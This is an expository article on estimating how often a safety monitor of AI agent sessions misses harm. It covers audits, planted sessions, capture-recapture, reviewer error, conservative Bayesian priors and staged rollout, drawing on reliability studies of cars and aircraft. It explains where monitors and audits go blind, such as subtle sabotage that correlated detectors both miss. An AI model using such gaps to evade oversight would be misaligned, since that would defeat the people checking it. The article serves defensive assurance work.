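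Dobi and colleagues also tested in simulation how strongly to weight by the score. Using the unmodified score narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than that, because an occasional violation with a low score then counts for a very large number of others. When they degraded the score, the estimate stayed correct on average and the interval widened by up to 63%.

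Using a score to choose which cases to label may not help if the score is bad. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared ways of estimating a deployed classifier's overall error rate from few labels. On a breast cancer data set with 50 labels, weighting by score did slightly worse than picking cases at random. Sorting the cases into groups first, and weighting only within each group, cut the mean squared error by about 40% compared with random picking. On images of handwritten digits with 100 labels, the grouped method cut it by almost 90%, though on another set of digits weighting without groups did better. For a monitor, grouping can at least guarantee that some of the reading goes to every kind of session, including those with low scores.

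### Letting a second model read everything

A second model could read all 999,000 unflagged sessions, which staff can't, and staff could check its answers on a sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. In its simplest form:

estimated harmful share = average prediction over the unopened sessions + average of (right answer − prediction) over the opened ones

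The second term removes the model's average error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with a factor that scales the predictions down when they are poor. For any fixed value of that factor, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that treating the model's answers as correct is invalid and makes false findings more likely. It also gives formulas for the number of human labels needed. If the predictions carry no information, that number is the same as it would be without the model.

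Suppose the second model marks 120 of the unflagged sessions as harmful. The random audit of 10,000 includes one of them, and staff agree that it was harmful but find no other harmful session in the audit. The plain audit would estimate 100 misses, and the combined formula gives about 120. But only one checked session supports the model's judgment of the other 119. The company would do better to review all 120. That would be another weighted audit, with the same doubt about the sessions that the second model did not mark.

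*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to the catch rate. The monitor's own score can serve as the prediction, so the owner doesn't need a second model. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 labelled cases, the method's standard error was never larger than that from the labels alone, and was usually smaller. But the outcome was common in those simulations, whereas a random monthly sample of 1,000 of the company's sessions would include a harmful one only about one month in ten. In the other months, the catch rate among the labelled cases is undefined because none of them is harmful.

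Training the second model on the audit's own labels can also make the confidence intervals unreliable. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time. Predicting each case with a model trained on the other cases raised this to 94%.

### Planting harmful sessions

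The company can also write harmful sessions itself, add them to the live stream and count how many the monitor flags. Airports test their baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the monitor flagged 299 planted sessions without a miss, the result would support a miss rate below 1%, but only for sessions like the planted ones.

The monitor's catch rate on planted sessions can differ from its catch rate on real harm because the two may contain different mixes of harm. Suppose it catches 95% of password thefts and 40% of slow sabotage. It will catch about 90% of planted sessions if nine in ten are thefts and the rest are sabotage, but only about 68% of real harm if that is half theft and half sabotage. The company can reweight the results if it knows the real mix, but reweighting can't correct for a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

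Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, make a similar objection about cars. They argue that a safety monitor's catch rate depends on which dangers the particular driving software creates. They therefore call it an illusory solution to measure the monitor's miss rate in simulation and multiply it by the rate at which the driving software gets into danger. Planted cases are better at proving a weakness than at proving reliability. If the monitor misses 30 of 50 planted sabotage sessions, the company knows that the monitor has a weakness, whatever the mix of real cases is.

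### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. The share of marked fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of all fish that they caught the first time. This is capture-recapture, and it works for monitors if the company has a second detector that fails for unrelated reasons:

estimated harmful sessions = (caught by monitor × caught by second detector) / caught by both

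Suppose staff check the second detector's flags and confirm 60 harmful sessions, 54 of which are among the monitor's 90. The estimated total is then 90 × 60 / 54, or 100 harmful sessions, and the monitor's estimated catch rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%. With so few sessions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 80% to 96%. That is far tighter than the random audit's 23%, and it requires reading perhaps a few hundred extra sessions.

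This estimate is tighter because it assumes much more. The month might really have contained 200 harmful sessions, 100 of them noisy and 100 too subtle for either detector to catch. If the monitor caught 90 of the noisy ones and the second detector caught 60, with 54 caught by both, the company would get the same numbers as before and the same estimate of 90%, but the true catch rate would be 45%. Two language models trained on similar data could easily miss the same sessions, just as Bloomfield and Rushby warned that a monitor and the driving software may fail together. With a third detector, analysts can check whether the detectors overlap more than chance would explain, but they still can't count what all three miss.

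Medicine has a correction method that does not assume the tests are independent. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the standard correction to patients who take three screening tests. It uses the rate of disease among patients who had the definitive check to estimate the rate among those who didn't. But this requires giving the definitive check to some of the patients whom every test cleared. The company would likewise have to audit a random sample of the sessions that neither detector flagged.

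### Waiting for someone to complain

Some misses come to light because a customer notices deleted files or another company traces an intrusion. These reports can reveal kinds of harm that the monitor wasn't trained to detect and its testers didn't anticipate, but they are incomplete. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms, and that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured share of views that went to harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

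Reports therefore set an upper limit on the catch rate, to go with the lower limit from audits. If customers report 15 harmful sessions that the monitor didn't flag, it caught at most 90 of 105, or 86%. Together with the clean audit of 10,000, this puts the catch rate between about 23% and 86%.

Reports also arrive late. If a fifth of misses surface within a month and half within a year, the latest month will look better than the same month a year ago, even when nothing has improved. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has claimed for yet. A fair comparison gives each month the same amount of time for reports to arrive, for example by counting only misses reported within 90 days of happening.

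### When the reviewer is wrong

Audits depend on reviewers giving the right answer. Suppose they recognise a share r of harmful sessions and wrongly condemn a share e of harmless ones. Dobi and colleagues give the result:

reported harmful share = r × true share + e × (1 − true share)

When harm is rare, e causes most of the error in the estimate. Suppose the 999,000 sessions contain only ten misses, and reviewers wrongly mark one harmless session in 1,000 as harmful. If they audit 10,000 sessions, they will report about ten misses, nearly all of them harmless sessions. Scaled up to all 999,000, that gives an estimate of about 1,000 misses and a catch rate of 8%.

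Solving the equation for the true share gives a known correction, (reported share − e) / (r − e). But the company would have to know e extremely precisely, since an error of 0.01 percentage points in e shifts the estimate by about 100 misses. It is much simpler to reread each of the ten reported misses more carefully.

Harm that reviewers overlook is harder to deal with, because nobody rechecks a session once it has passed. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) compared methods for combining several annotators' labels into one answer. On two-class data sets, the best methods recovered about 86% of the rarer class. If the company's reviewers did as well, its clean audit of 10,000 would be consistent with up to about 348 misses instead of 299, and the lowest plausible catch rate would be 21%. The company could measure r by planting known harmful sessions among those that reviewers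 read, although reviewers may find planted sabotage easier to spot than real sabotage.

Staff may also investigate flagged sessions thoroughly and skim the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification, and warns that checking positive results better than negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. In one study of blood clots in the lung, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray of the arteries. The researchers relied on a different check for the other 74.

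For these measurements, Pinterest has a language model do most of the labelling, which costs about 95% less than human review. Dobi and colleagues give examples of daily audits with 10,000 to 100,000 labels, so auditing 259,000 sessions a month is plausible. Staff could recheck every session the model labels harmful. But the auditing model and the monitor might miss the same sessions, in which case even a huge audit that found nothing harmful would provide very little evidence that the monitor is reliable. Dobi and colleagues check their model against human labels on a random sample, but a random sample of the company's unflagged sessions would contain almost no harmful ones to test it on.

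### When the monitor stepped in

The 90 catches need checking too, because a command that the monitor blocked before it ran may have been harmless.

Salako and Muhammad want analysts to determine the right answer for each case without reference to the monitor's score, and to log whether it came from what happened or from a reconstruction. They cite a large American trial of connected vehicles as a precedent for such detailed records. The trial recorded vehicle data ten times a second along with video, and analysts sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and valid rejections.

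A later intervention can also hide a miss. For example, a monitor might allow a dangerous manoeuvre, then brake a second later and narrowly avoid a collision. The recording ends safely, so an analyst who looks only at outcomes will mark the monitor's first decision as correct. To find the miss, the analyst has to work out where the car would have gone without the braking.

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork in a simulator. Terrosi and colleagues first let the driving software run without a monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and recorded everything it did. They then replayed each run with the monitor running but unable to brake until two seconds before the crash. They counted earlier alerts as false alarms and measured the catch rate as the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. Letting the monitor brake from the start would have spoiled the comparison, because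 a false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. Their method leaves out accidents that false alarms cause, such as rear-end collisions when the car brakes for no reason.

Nobody can rerun a trip on real roads. Analysts can simulate where the car would have gone, but they also need to model whether other drivers would have swerved or braked. A blocked agent command is easier to check in one respect, because the company can run it in a sealed copy of the system and see whether it deletes anything. What the agent would have done next is less certain, because language models can respond differently each time. One replay shows one possible continuation, and several give a rough idea of how often harm would have followed.

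Salako and Muhammad assume that the resulting answers are credible enough to use and don't model the doubt about them. An owner can at least calculate the catch rate with and without the disputed catches. If 20 of the 90 catches are disputed and the month had ten misses, the rate is 90% with them and 87.5% without them. If there were 299 misses, the rates are 23% and 19%. Disputes about blocked sessions change the catch rate by a few points, while the unopened sessions could change it by more than 60 points, so staff time is better spent on the unflagged sessions than on the disputes.

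## Adding the confidence held before deployment

The calculations so far use only the monitor's operating history, as if the company had never tried the monitor before switching it on. In practice, the company will have run it on planted sessions and compared it with earlier versions. Prior confidence is the probability that an assessor assigns to a reliability claim based on such evidence, before observing any operation. Strong prior confidence can cut the history needed by three quarters, but it is difficult to justify, and difficult to use without adding assumptions that nobody has evidence for.

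### Updating a belief about the miss rate

Suppose an assessor believes there is an 80% chance that the monitor misses 0.1% of harmful cases and a 20% chance that it misses 5%. The monitor then catches 59 harmful cases in a row. A monitor with the lower miss rate would do that 94% of the time, and one with the higher rate 4.8% of the time. Multiplying these figures by the prior probabilities of the two rates gives 0.754 and 0.0097. The probability of the lower rate is now 0.754 / (0.754 + 0.0097), or 98.7%. If the monitor misses the sixtieth case, the first product shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of only 20, so the probability of the lower rate falls to 61%.

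In practice, an assessor has to consider every miss rate from 0% to 100%. After k misses in n harmful cases, the assessor applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the prior weight of each miss rate p by p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), then rescaling the weights to add up to one. Choosing the prior is the hard part, because the prior has to give a probability to every range of miss rates, including rates too low for anyone to have measured.

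Analysts usually choose a mathematically convenient curve to represent prior confidence, and the choice can matter a great deal. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, compare three curves from the same family, each with an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that the failure probability is no higher than this average is 60% under the first curve, 63% under the second and 83% under the third. Few assessors could say which curve matches their evidence. A long record with many failures would eventually correct a bad choice, but safety records contain few failures or none. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that with so few failures, even the uniform prior can be dangerously optimistic.

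Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the assumed shape of the prior can reduce the number of clean cases needed. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean cases give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only three numbers from that prior: the probabilities that the failure probability is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. An assessor who accepts those three numbers and assumes nothing else needs 46,861 clean cases, about ten times as many, to reach the same conclusion.

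### Working from the worst prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is below 0.01%", instead of choosing a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the worst conclusion that any of them gives after the observed record. Every other prior that fits the stated beliefs gives a result at least as good, so nobody has to believe the worst one.

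In the simplest version, the assessor states one number, P0, the probability that the system has no faults and will never fail. The assessor doesn't know how often the system would fail if it did have faults. The system has handled k cases without a failure, and the owner wants to know the chance of at least one failure in the next r × k cases.

Suppose for now that all the doubt, 1 − P0, falls on a single failure probability y. Let x be the chance that such a faulty system would have survived the record, so x = (1 − y)^k. Its chance of surviving the future cases as well is x^r. There are two ways to have seen a clean record:

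- The system has no faults. This has probability P0.
- The system has faults and survived anyway. This has probability (1 − P0)x.

Only the second kind of system can fail later, and it does so with probability 1 − x^r. The chance of a future failure, given the clean record, is therefore

(1 − P0) × x × (1 − x^r) / (P0 + (1 − P0) × x)

The assessor doesn't know x, so the conservative answer is the maximum of this expression over all x between 0 and 1.

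Spreading the doubt over several failure probabilities cannot make the answer worse. If φ is the maximum of the ratio, the numerator is at most φ times the denominator for every x, and this remains true when both are averaged over any mixture of values of x. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), Strigini and Povyakalo proved in 2013 that a two-point prior is the worst one.

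With P0 = 0.9 and r = 5, the owner is 90% confident that the system has no faults and wants a prediction for a future period five times as long as the record. The maximum is at x = 0.69. A faulty system of this kind had a 10% prior probability and a 69% chance of surviving the record, so after the clean record its probability is 0.069 / 0.969, or 7.1%. It has an 84% chance of failing in the future period. Multiplying 7.1% by 84% gives a 6% chance of failure in that period.

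The number of cases doesn't appear in the result, which is 6% whether the record has 300 cases and the future 1,500, or the record has 3,000 and the future 15,000. As the record grows, the doubt in the worst prior shifts to a lower failure probability, at which the longer record would still have had a 69% chance of containing no failures. This failure probability is about 0.12% with 300 cases and about 0.012% with 3,000.

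| Future operation, compared with the past | No faults: 50% confident | 90% confident | 99% confident | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 17% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 5 times | 35% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 10 times | 40% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 91% |
| unlimited | 50% | 10% | 1% | 100% |

Each entry is the chance of at least one failure in the future period. As that period lengthens, the risk approaches certainty under a uniform prior, but levels off below certainty if the prior includes some probability that the monitor has no faults. The owner can also calculate the confidence horizon, which is how much future operation a clean record covers at a required confidence.

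The simplest version stops working after the first failure. That failure proves the system has faults, so P0 no longer helps, and the assessor has specified nothing about how unreliable a faulty system might be. The worst-case prior then assigns the remaining probability to a system that fails almost every time, and the conservative probability of surviving any future period drops to zero. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows that, to avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for more detailed beliefs, including strong confidence that the system is very reliable even if it isn't perfect.

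### From 275 million miles to 69 million

Zhao and colleagues replace "no faults" with a target. The assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, the engineering goal, and wants confidence c that it is at most p, a less demanding bound. If the record is clean, the worst prior puts θ exactly on the goal and the rest just above p. The number of clean cases needed is then

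n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

The method has been applied to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor with no prior evidence needs 275 million miles without a death to support this claim. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident of that, the method requires 476 million miles, more than the standard calculation does.

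The same formula works for the company's agent monitor. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1%, and its engineering goal is 0.01%:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01% | Harmful cases needed, no miss | Months at 100 harmful cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 517 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 296 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 211 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 157 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 76 | 0.8 |

With 50% prior confidence, the company needs almost as many cases as the 299 it would need with no prior. It needs substantially fewer only if it is already fairly sure that the monitor is far better than the claim requires.

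The goal must also be well below the bound. The company needs 149 cases with 90% confidence in a goal of 0.5% instead of 0.01%, and 741 if the goal is 0.9%. A clean record is weak evidence that a monitor misses 0.9% of harmful cases rather than slightly more than 1%. No amount of clean operation can support a bound below the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the monitor is better than its goal.

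The advantage disappears when failures occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with one death and a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.88 billion. With 43 deaths and a bound of 8.72 per billion, the conservative method requires about 12 times as many miles as the uniform prior.

After a failure, the result also depends on the assumed lower limit on the fatality rate, which had no effect before. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a rate below one death in 10^15 miles, since a tyre can always burst. Under their formula, a car with one death on its record needs about 1.56 billion miles in total to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. Raising the limit to one in 10^12 would cut that distance to about 920 million miles. An assessor would have little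 basis for choosing between the two limits.

### Whether a learned monitor can have such a prior

The 90% confidence has to be justified by evidence from before deployment. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, or verification of safety systems that don't use machine learning and are simple enough to check by conventional methods. They say that no one has yet solved the problem of justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the levels of safety that people now want from self-driving cars.

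Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems with learned components may be "ineligible for CBI", or conservative Bayesian inference. The method requires prior confidence that the software has no faults. In their account, this confidence comes from classical assurance, in which engineers find the hazards, derive requirements from them and verify that the software meets every one. Someone who is 95% confident that no faults remain can use CBI to make a prediction for a period ten times as long as the operating record. By the formula above, the chance of a failure in that period is at most 3.6%. But nobody understands a learned component well enough to give a serious probability that it has no faults.

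The usual reply is to replace prior confidence in perfection with prior confidence that the failure probability is within a small, nonzero bound. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* does this for neural networks, using a bound such as one failure in 10,000 cases. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts from 80% confidence in the same bound for a self-driving car. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) accept that a nuclear protection system may be simple enough to have no faults, but say that nobody can expect this of driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

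The reply makes the mathematics usable but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the company's monitor has caught 300 harmful cases without a miss. With 90% confidence in no faults, the chance of a miss in the next 1,500 cases was at most 6%. With 90% confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.01%, that limit rises to 19%, because a monitor that meets this goal can still have a 14% chance of missing at least one case in 1,500. The ceiling in the table also no longer applies, because a monitor with any miss rate above zero will miss something if it operates for long enough.

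The reply also does not answer the harder half of the objection, because someone still has to justify the 90% prior confidence. The obvious evidence is a large test. Starting from a uniform prior, if the monitor caught all of about 23,000 planted harmful sessions, the company could be 90% confident that its miss rate on sessions like those is at most 0.01%. If the company's assessor is 80% sure that real harm resembles the planted kind, and gives the test no credit otherwise, the prior confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The company then needs about 200 real harmful cases instead of 76.

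So a learned monitor can have a prior, but a weaker one than a simple shutdown system can. Its strength depends mostly on how well the tests represent real use. The fall from 275 million miles to 69 million is a poor guide to what such a monitor's owner can expect, because Zhao and colleagues justify the 90% prior confidence in that example partly by the presence of safety channels that don't rely on machine learning.

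Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for turning evidence of this kind into probabilities, such as showing experts possible successes and failures and asking how surprised they would be by each. Reasonable experts may still arrive at different figures, so the assessor should repeat the calculation across the whole range and see whether the conclusion changes. The company's conclusion would change, because the required record falls from 211 cases at 70% prior confidence to 76 at 90%.

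### What one failure does to a vehicle monitor's record

Salako and Muhammad (2026) apply the method to the monitor in a self-driving car. Their assessor is 90% confident, before any operation, that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors in 10 billion cases. The assessor also believes that the monitor cannot be perfect. In one version, the assessor believes that the probabilities of a miss and of a false alarm are each at least one in 10^15 per case. To support assuming some lower limit, they cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets, which found persistent errors. They chose their reliability targets for illustration and did not derive them from a safety standard.

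As long as the monitor has made no errors, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the number of cases it needs. For 95% confidence that it makes at most one error in 100 million cases, it needs about 76 million error-free cases. For at most one error in a billion, it needs about 840 million. Distinguishing misses from false alarms doesn't change these numbers yet, because there are no errors to classify.

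Then the monitor makes one error, and the assessor's confidence drops below 95%. How many more clean cases would restore it depends on how long the first record was, on whether the log shows which kind of error occurred, and on which prior beliefs the assessor can justify:

| Log and prior beliefs | Further clean cases needed after one error, following about 900 billion clean cases |
|---|---|
| The log records an error but not its kind | about 10 billion |
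| The log records the kind, and each kind has a minimum probability | about 10 trillion (10^13) |
| The log records the kind, and only the two together have a minimum | no number is enough |

After 900 billion clean cases, the record supports a bound barely above the engineering goal. If the assessor can't tell from the log what kind of error occurred, a monitor that meets the goal and one whose error rate is slightly above the bound are almost equally likely to have produced one error. The assessor therefore learns little from the error and regains the lost confidence fairly soon.

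When the logged error was a miss, a sceptic has another explanation that is consistent with all the stated beliefs. A monitor that meets the goal might make almost entirely false alarms, with only a one in 10^15 chance of a miss, while the errors of a monitor that falls short of the bound might be misses. A single miss would then be about 100,000 times as likely to come from the bad monitor as from the good one, and it would take some 10 trillion clean cases to outweigh it.

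In the last row, the sceptic is free to suppose that a good monitor never misses. One miss would then prove that the monitor is not good, and no later success could change that. The same reasoning applies to a false alarm.

For shorter records, the kind of error matters much less. By the paper's formulas, a monitor with 76 million clean cases and one error needs about 1.5 billion more clean cases if the log doesn't record the kind of error, and 1.6 billion more if it does and each kind has a minimum probability. Both figures are about 20 times the original record. If the assessor can't justify a minimum for each kind, no number of further clean cases is enough after one recorded miss, however short the record was.

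One error in 900 billion cases could reduce confidence in a monitor to zero. Salako and Muhammad's earlier paper calls it misguided to see this result as absurd. It shows that the evidence has not ruled out a very bad explanation, and the assessor can respond by looking for evidence that does. For example, data from similar monitors might show that all of them produce both misses and false alarms at some minimum rate.

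The owner should log the kind of every error, even though this makes the result look worse. The coarse log gives a lower number only because it hides a possibility that the assessor would have to consider with better records. If the kinds are already lost, Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can stay conservative by working out the confidence for every possible combination of kinds and taking the lowest. Two errors of unknown kind have three possible combinations: two misses, two false alarms, or one of each.

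The bound in all these results covers misses and false alarms together, so even a disconnected monitor can meet a strict bound when harm is rare. Salako and Muhammad say assessors can extend the method to catch rates, which would suit the company's monitor better.

### When more clean cases lower confidence

A mass-produced car model could collect ten trillion cases in about nine months, if a million cars were each driven for an hour a day and recorded ten cases a second. But the formulas above assume that neighbouring cases are independent, and the assessor can use the design effect to correct for correlation only if they can estimate it. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who believes that cases are probably independent but isn't certain.

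Their model has two unknown numbers: the probability that a case fails, and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the two are equal, cases are independent. If a failure is more likely after a failure, both failures and successes come in runs. At the extreme, every case has the same outcome as the first, so the system either always fails or never fails. If such a system has a failure probability of 1%, it has a 99% chance of showing no failures, however many cases it handles.

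Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who sees a 5% chance that failures cluster in this way. As clean cases accumulated, the conservative confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would have if the assessor had been certain that cases were independent. It then peaked and fell towards zero.

A simplified example with three possibilities shows why. An assessor of the company's monitor believes that

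- there is a 90% chance that it misses 0.01% of harmful cases, independently;
- there is a 5% chance that it misses slightly over 1%, independently;
- there is a 5% chance that it misses slightly over 1%, but either misses every harmful case in the record or catches them all.

The company wants 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1%. The first few hundred clean cases nearly eliminate the second possibility, since a monitor with independent misses at the rate it assumes would probably have missed something by then. Confidence in the claim rises from 90% to a peak of 94.5% after about 460 cases. Further clean cases don't weaken the third possibility, because under it a clean record is equally likely at any length. They slowly weaken the first, because even a monitor that misses only one case in 10,000 should eventually miss one. Confidence falls back to 90% after about 7,000 clean cases and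 is below 50% after 30,000.

| Clean harmful cases | Confidence that the miss rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 460 | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.3% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 30,000 | 48% |

A monitor with 30,000 clean cases may well be better than its goal, but the assessor never claimed that. In this example, the worst prior puts the 90% confidence on a miss rate of exactly 0.01%. Some prior confidence in much lower miss rates would delay the fall in confidence, and prior confidence that the monitor has no faults would prevent it. If the 90% were on a miss rate of zero, confidence would level off at 94.8%. Salako and Zhao find the same difference between a nuclear protection system that may be perfect and driving software that can't be. Bloomfield and Rushby's doubt about learned components therefore matters here too, because the assessor of a learned monitor can't rely on the belief that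 it has no faults, which is the only belief that would prevent the fall.

Salako and Zhao make the all-or-nothing monitor more plausible by giving two realistic ways in which an unreliable system can produce a long clean record. The test cases may be too easy, or the method for judging the results may miss failures. Either could happen to an agent monitor, if nearly all the harmful cases it sees are of one obvious kind or if its reviewers miss the same harm that it misses. More months of the same record would then add no evidence that the monitor is reliable.

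Salako and Muhammad obtained a similar rise and fall for the vehicle monitor, using a model that treats misses and false alarms separately. These models are simple. Salako and Zhao's model links each case only to the one before it, so it leaves out, for example, seasonal failures and changes caused by software updates.

An assessor can even be more confident after a few failures than after none, as Salako and Zhao found for self-driving cars. In the example above, if the monitor misses one harmful case and catches the next, that rules out the third possibility, because an all-or-nothing monitor can't do that. With one such miss in 470 harmful cases, the assessor's confidence in a miss rate below 1% reaches 95%, higher than it could get after any number of cases without a miss.

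## Extending operation in stages

Supporting a strict claim about a monitor's miss rate can take years, but the owner may only need to decide whether to let it run for another month. Bishop and colleagues address this smaller decision by asking how likely a system is to get through the next period without a mishap, rather than whether it is safe enough for its whole service life. A mishap is whatever event the assessor wants to avoid, from a fatal crash to a breach of a preset safety limit.

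For a fleet of cars, the claim might be a 90% chance that the self-driving software causes no accident in the next year. Based on that claim, a regulator could permit one more year of driving, and an insurer could set a premium. If the year passes without an accident, the longer record supports a claim about a longer period, perhaps with more cars. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping confidence.

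### The confidence horizon

The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that a clean record covers. Bishop and colleagues express it as k times the record so far. The worst-case formula in the previous section gives k from the confidence the assessor requires and their prior confidence that the system has no faults.

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence in no mishap | For 95% | For 99% | Horizon in calendar time, steadily growing fleet |
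|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 2.32 × past |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.45 × past |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 × past |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.41 × past |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.22 × past |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 × past |

An assessor with 82% prior confidence who has seen one clean year can be 95% confident that the next year will also be clean. With 92% prior confidence, the assessor can be 95% confident of five more clean years. To be 95% confident about a period 100 times as long as the record, the assessor needs 95% prior confidence, so the record adds almost nothing.

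If the number of vehicles stays the same, the horizon converts directly into calendar time. In a one-year pilot with k = 5, two clean months cover the remaining ten.

### Why growth shortens the horizon

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose a factory adds r vehicles a month, and each one starts work at once and does the same amount of driving. After t months the fleet has r × t vehicles. Its operation so far, in vehicle-months, is the area of a triangle with base t and height r × t:

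past operation = r × t² / 2

The horizon adds k times as much, so by the time it ends the total will be (k + 1) × r × t² / 2. If it ends h months from now, the total will also be r × (t + h)² / 2. Setting the two equal gives (t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², and therefore

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

With k = 5, a clean year covers about the next year and a half instead of the next five years. If the production rate is constant, it cancels out, so the result is the same for ten vehicles a month as for 1,000.

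A sudden increase in the rate causes a sharper drop in the horizon. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run for two years without a mishap on a restricted site, such as a mine. With k = 5, their 120 vehicle-months support another 600, enough for those five vehicles to work for ten years. Then a production line starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the horizon falls to ten months. If the line makes only three vehicles a month for its first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

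The use of AI agents may grow faster than a production line's output can. If the amount of work doubles at regular intervals, the total to date doubles too, and the horizon ends when that total has grown by a factor of k + 1, which takes log₂(k + 1) doubling times. With k = 1, a company whose agent sessions double every six months therefore always has a horizon of six months, however long its clean record is.

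### From one car to nine

For cars on public roads, nobody can claim much confidence that the software is perfect. Bishop and colleagues consider a decision maker who is 80% confident, based on simulations and track tests, that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is near the average for human drivers. The decision maker requires a 90% chance of no mishap during testing, which gives k = 3. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

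One car drives for a month without a mishap. That record supports three more vehicle-months, so three cars drive in the second month. If they also have no mishaps, the record grows to four vehicle-months and the horizon to 12, which is more than enough for nine cars to drive in the third month. If that month also passes without a mishap, the record is 13 vehicle-months and the horizon is 39, which nine cars use up in 4.3 months.

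This calculation treats a very low accident rate as zero. Over 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, a car that just meets the target has a 1% chance of an accident, much less than the 10% the decision maker allows. Bishop and colleagues accept the approximation up to that point. Nine cars would reach 100 vehicle-months less than ten months after the third month.

The first month needs its own justification, because there is no operating record yet to triple. At that point, the decision maker has only the 80% prior confidence. In the worst case, the remaining 20% is the probability that the car is almost certain to have a mishap straight away, so the risk in the first month could be twice what the decision maker accepts later. Accident-free months are also weaker evidence than they may seem. A car that averages one accident every million kilometres, 100 times the target rate, would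 have about an 88% chance of completing the pilot's first 130,000 kilometres without one.

### Six months at a time in aviation

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses the same reasoning to explain how aircraft certification works. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the entire life of an aircraft type, which may include 100 million to a billion flights. There might be only 1,000 test flights before certification, too few on their own to support a prediction for the type's whole life.

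On the first day, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. With the tenfold multiplier that Bloomfield and Rushby use, 1,000 clean test flights would support confidence in about 10,000 more. Ten aircraft flying five times a day would make fewer flights than that in six months. Those flights then become part of the record that supports the next six months, with a larger fleet.

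Bloomfield and Rushby describe the process in yearly steps, starting with 10,000 hours of testing to support 100,000 hours of service. If every step added ten times the hours already accumulated, the total would grow elevenfold each time and pass a billion hours after five steps. A fleet that grows more slowly has some margin.

Aircraft software starts with an advantage that a learned monitor lacks. Rushby and colleagues suppose that classical assurance could justify 99% confidence that the software has no faults, though they present this as a hypothesis even for aircraft. They propose asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that passed a given set of checks would ever fail because of a flaw those checks should have caught.

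### Three stages for a learned monitor

The company can introduce its agent monitor in three stages: silent running, advisory alarms, and authority to stop the agents. Each stage tests something different, so a clean record in one is only partial evidence that the monitor is ready for the next.

In silent running, the monitor classifies live sessions and logs its verdicts, but nobody acts on them. Staff review sessions without seeing those verdicts. Because the monitor doesn't interrupt any session, reviewers can see what happened and don't have to guess what would have happened. The false alarm rate becomes clear quickly, but measuring misses still takes the large audits and planted sessions described earlier.

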